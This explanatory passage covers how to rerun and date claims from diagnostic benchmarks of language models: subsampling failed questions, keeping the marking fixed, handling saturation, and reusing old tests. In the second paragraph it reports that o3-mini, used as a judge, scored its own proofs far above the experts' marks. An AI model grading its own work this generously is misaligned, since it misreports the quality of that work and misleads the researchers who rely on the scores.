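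A rerun needn't cover the whole test. If a panel failed 25 of 500 questions, a researcher can give a new model those 25 and 50 of the others chosen at random. At ten attempts per question, this takes 750 replies instead of 5,000. The random sample shows whether the model is working normally under the test conditions. One of the original models should repeat the 25 questions too, because some of its failures may have been bad luck. An open model is best for this, since a company can withdraw a closed one.

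The marking has to stay the same too. When Petrov and colleagues tried using language models instead of human experts as judges, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts had given them 0.9. A team that switched to this cheaper marking for a retest would have reported a large improvement even if the model had not changed.

If the new model passes, the author should add the result to the claim and keep the original date. The claim might then read, "All 16 entries failed these 12 puzzles on 1 December 2026, and Model Y solved nine of them on 1 June 2027." If the new model fails, the author can extend the claim to that model and date.

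#### When scores reach the top

Most models eventually pass a benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. When a diagnostic benchmark saturates, it usually means that most models no longer have the weakness, at least on questions of that kind. The author should say so on the benchmark's page and give the date, because other people will keep citing the original claim.

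An expert needs to check the few remaining errors before anyone treats them as a new shared failure, since a large share may come from wrong answer keys. If the errors are real, the author can write more questions of the same type and test the models on those. Where a program generates the problems, making them larger may be enough. Valmeekam and colleagues did this when they tested o1-preview, going from problems with at most five blocks to problems with 6 to 20.

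An old test can still show whether a new model has lost an ability that earlier ones had, and it can supply weak models with questions they sometimes answer correctly. It may also help rank strong models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* compared pairs of correct solutions to easy questions, and its estimates of ability had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the saturated scores alone. When each field was analyzed separately, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The method is a reasonable stopgap while someone writes harder questions, but it did poorly on the first reasoning models, so it is a bad way to judge a model trained in a new way.
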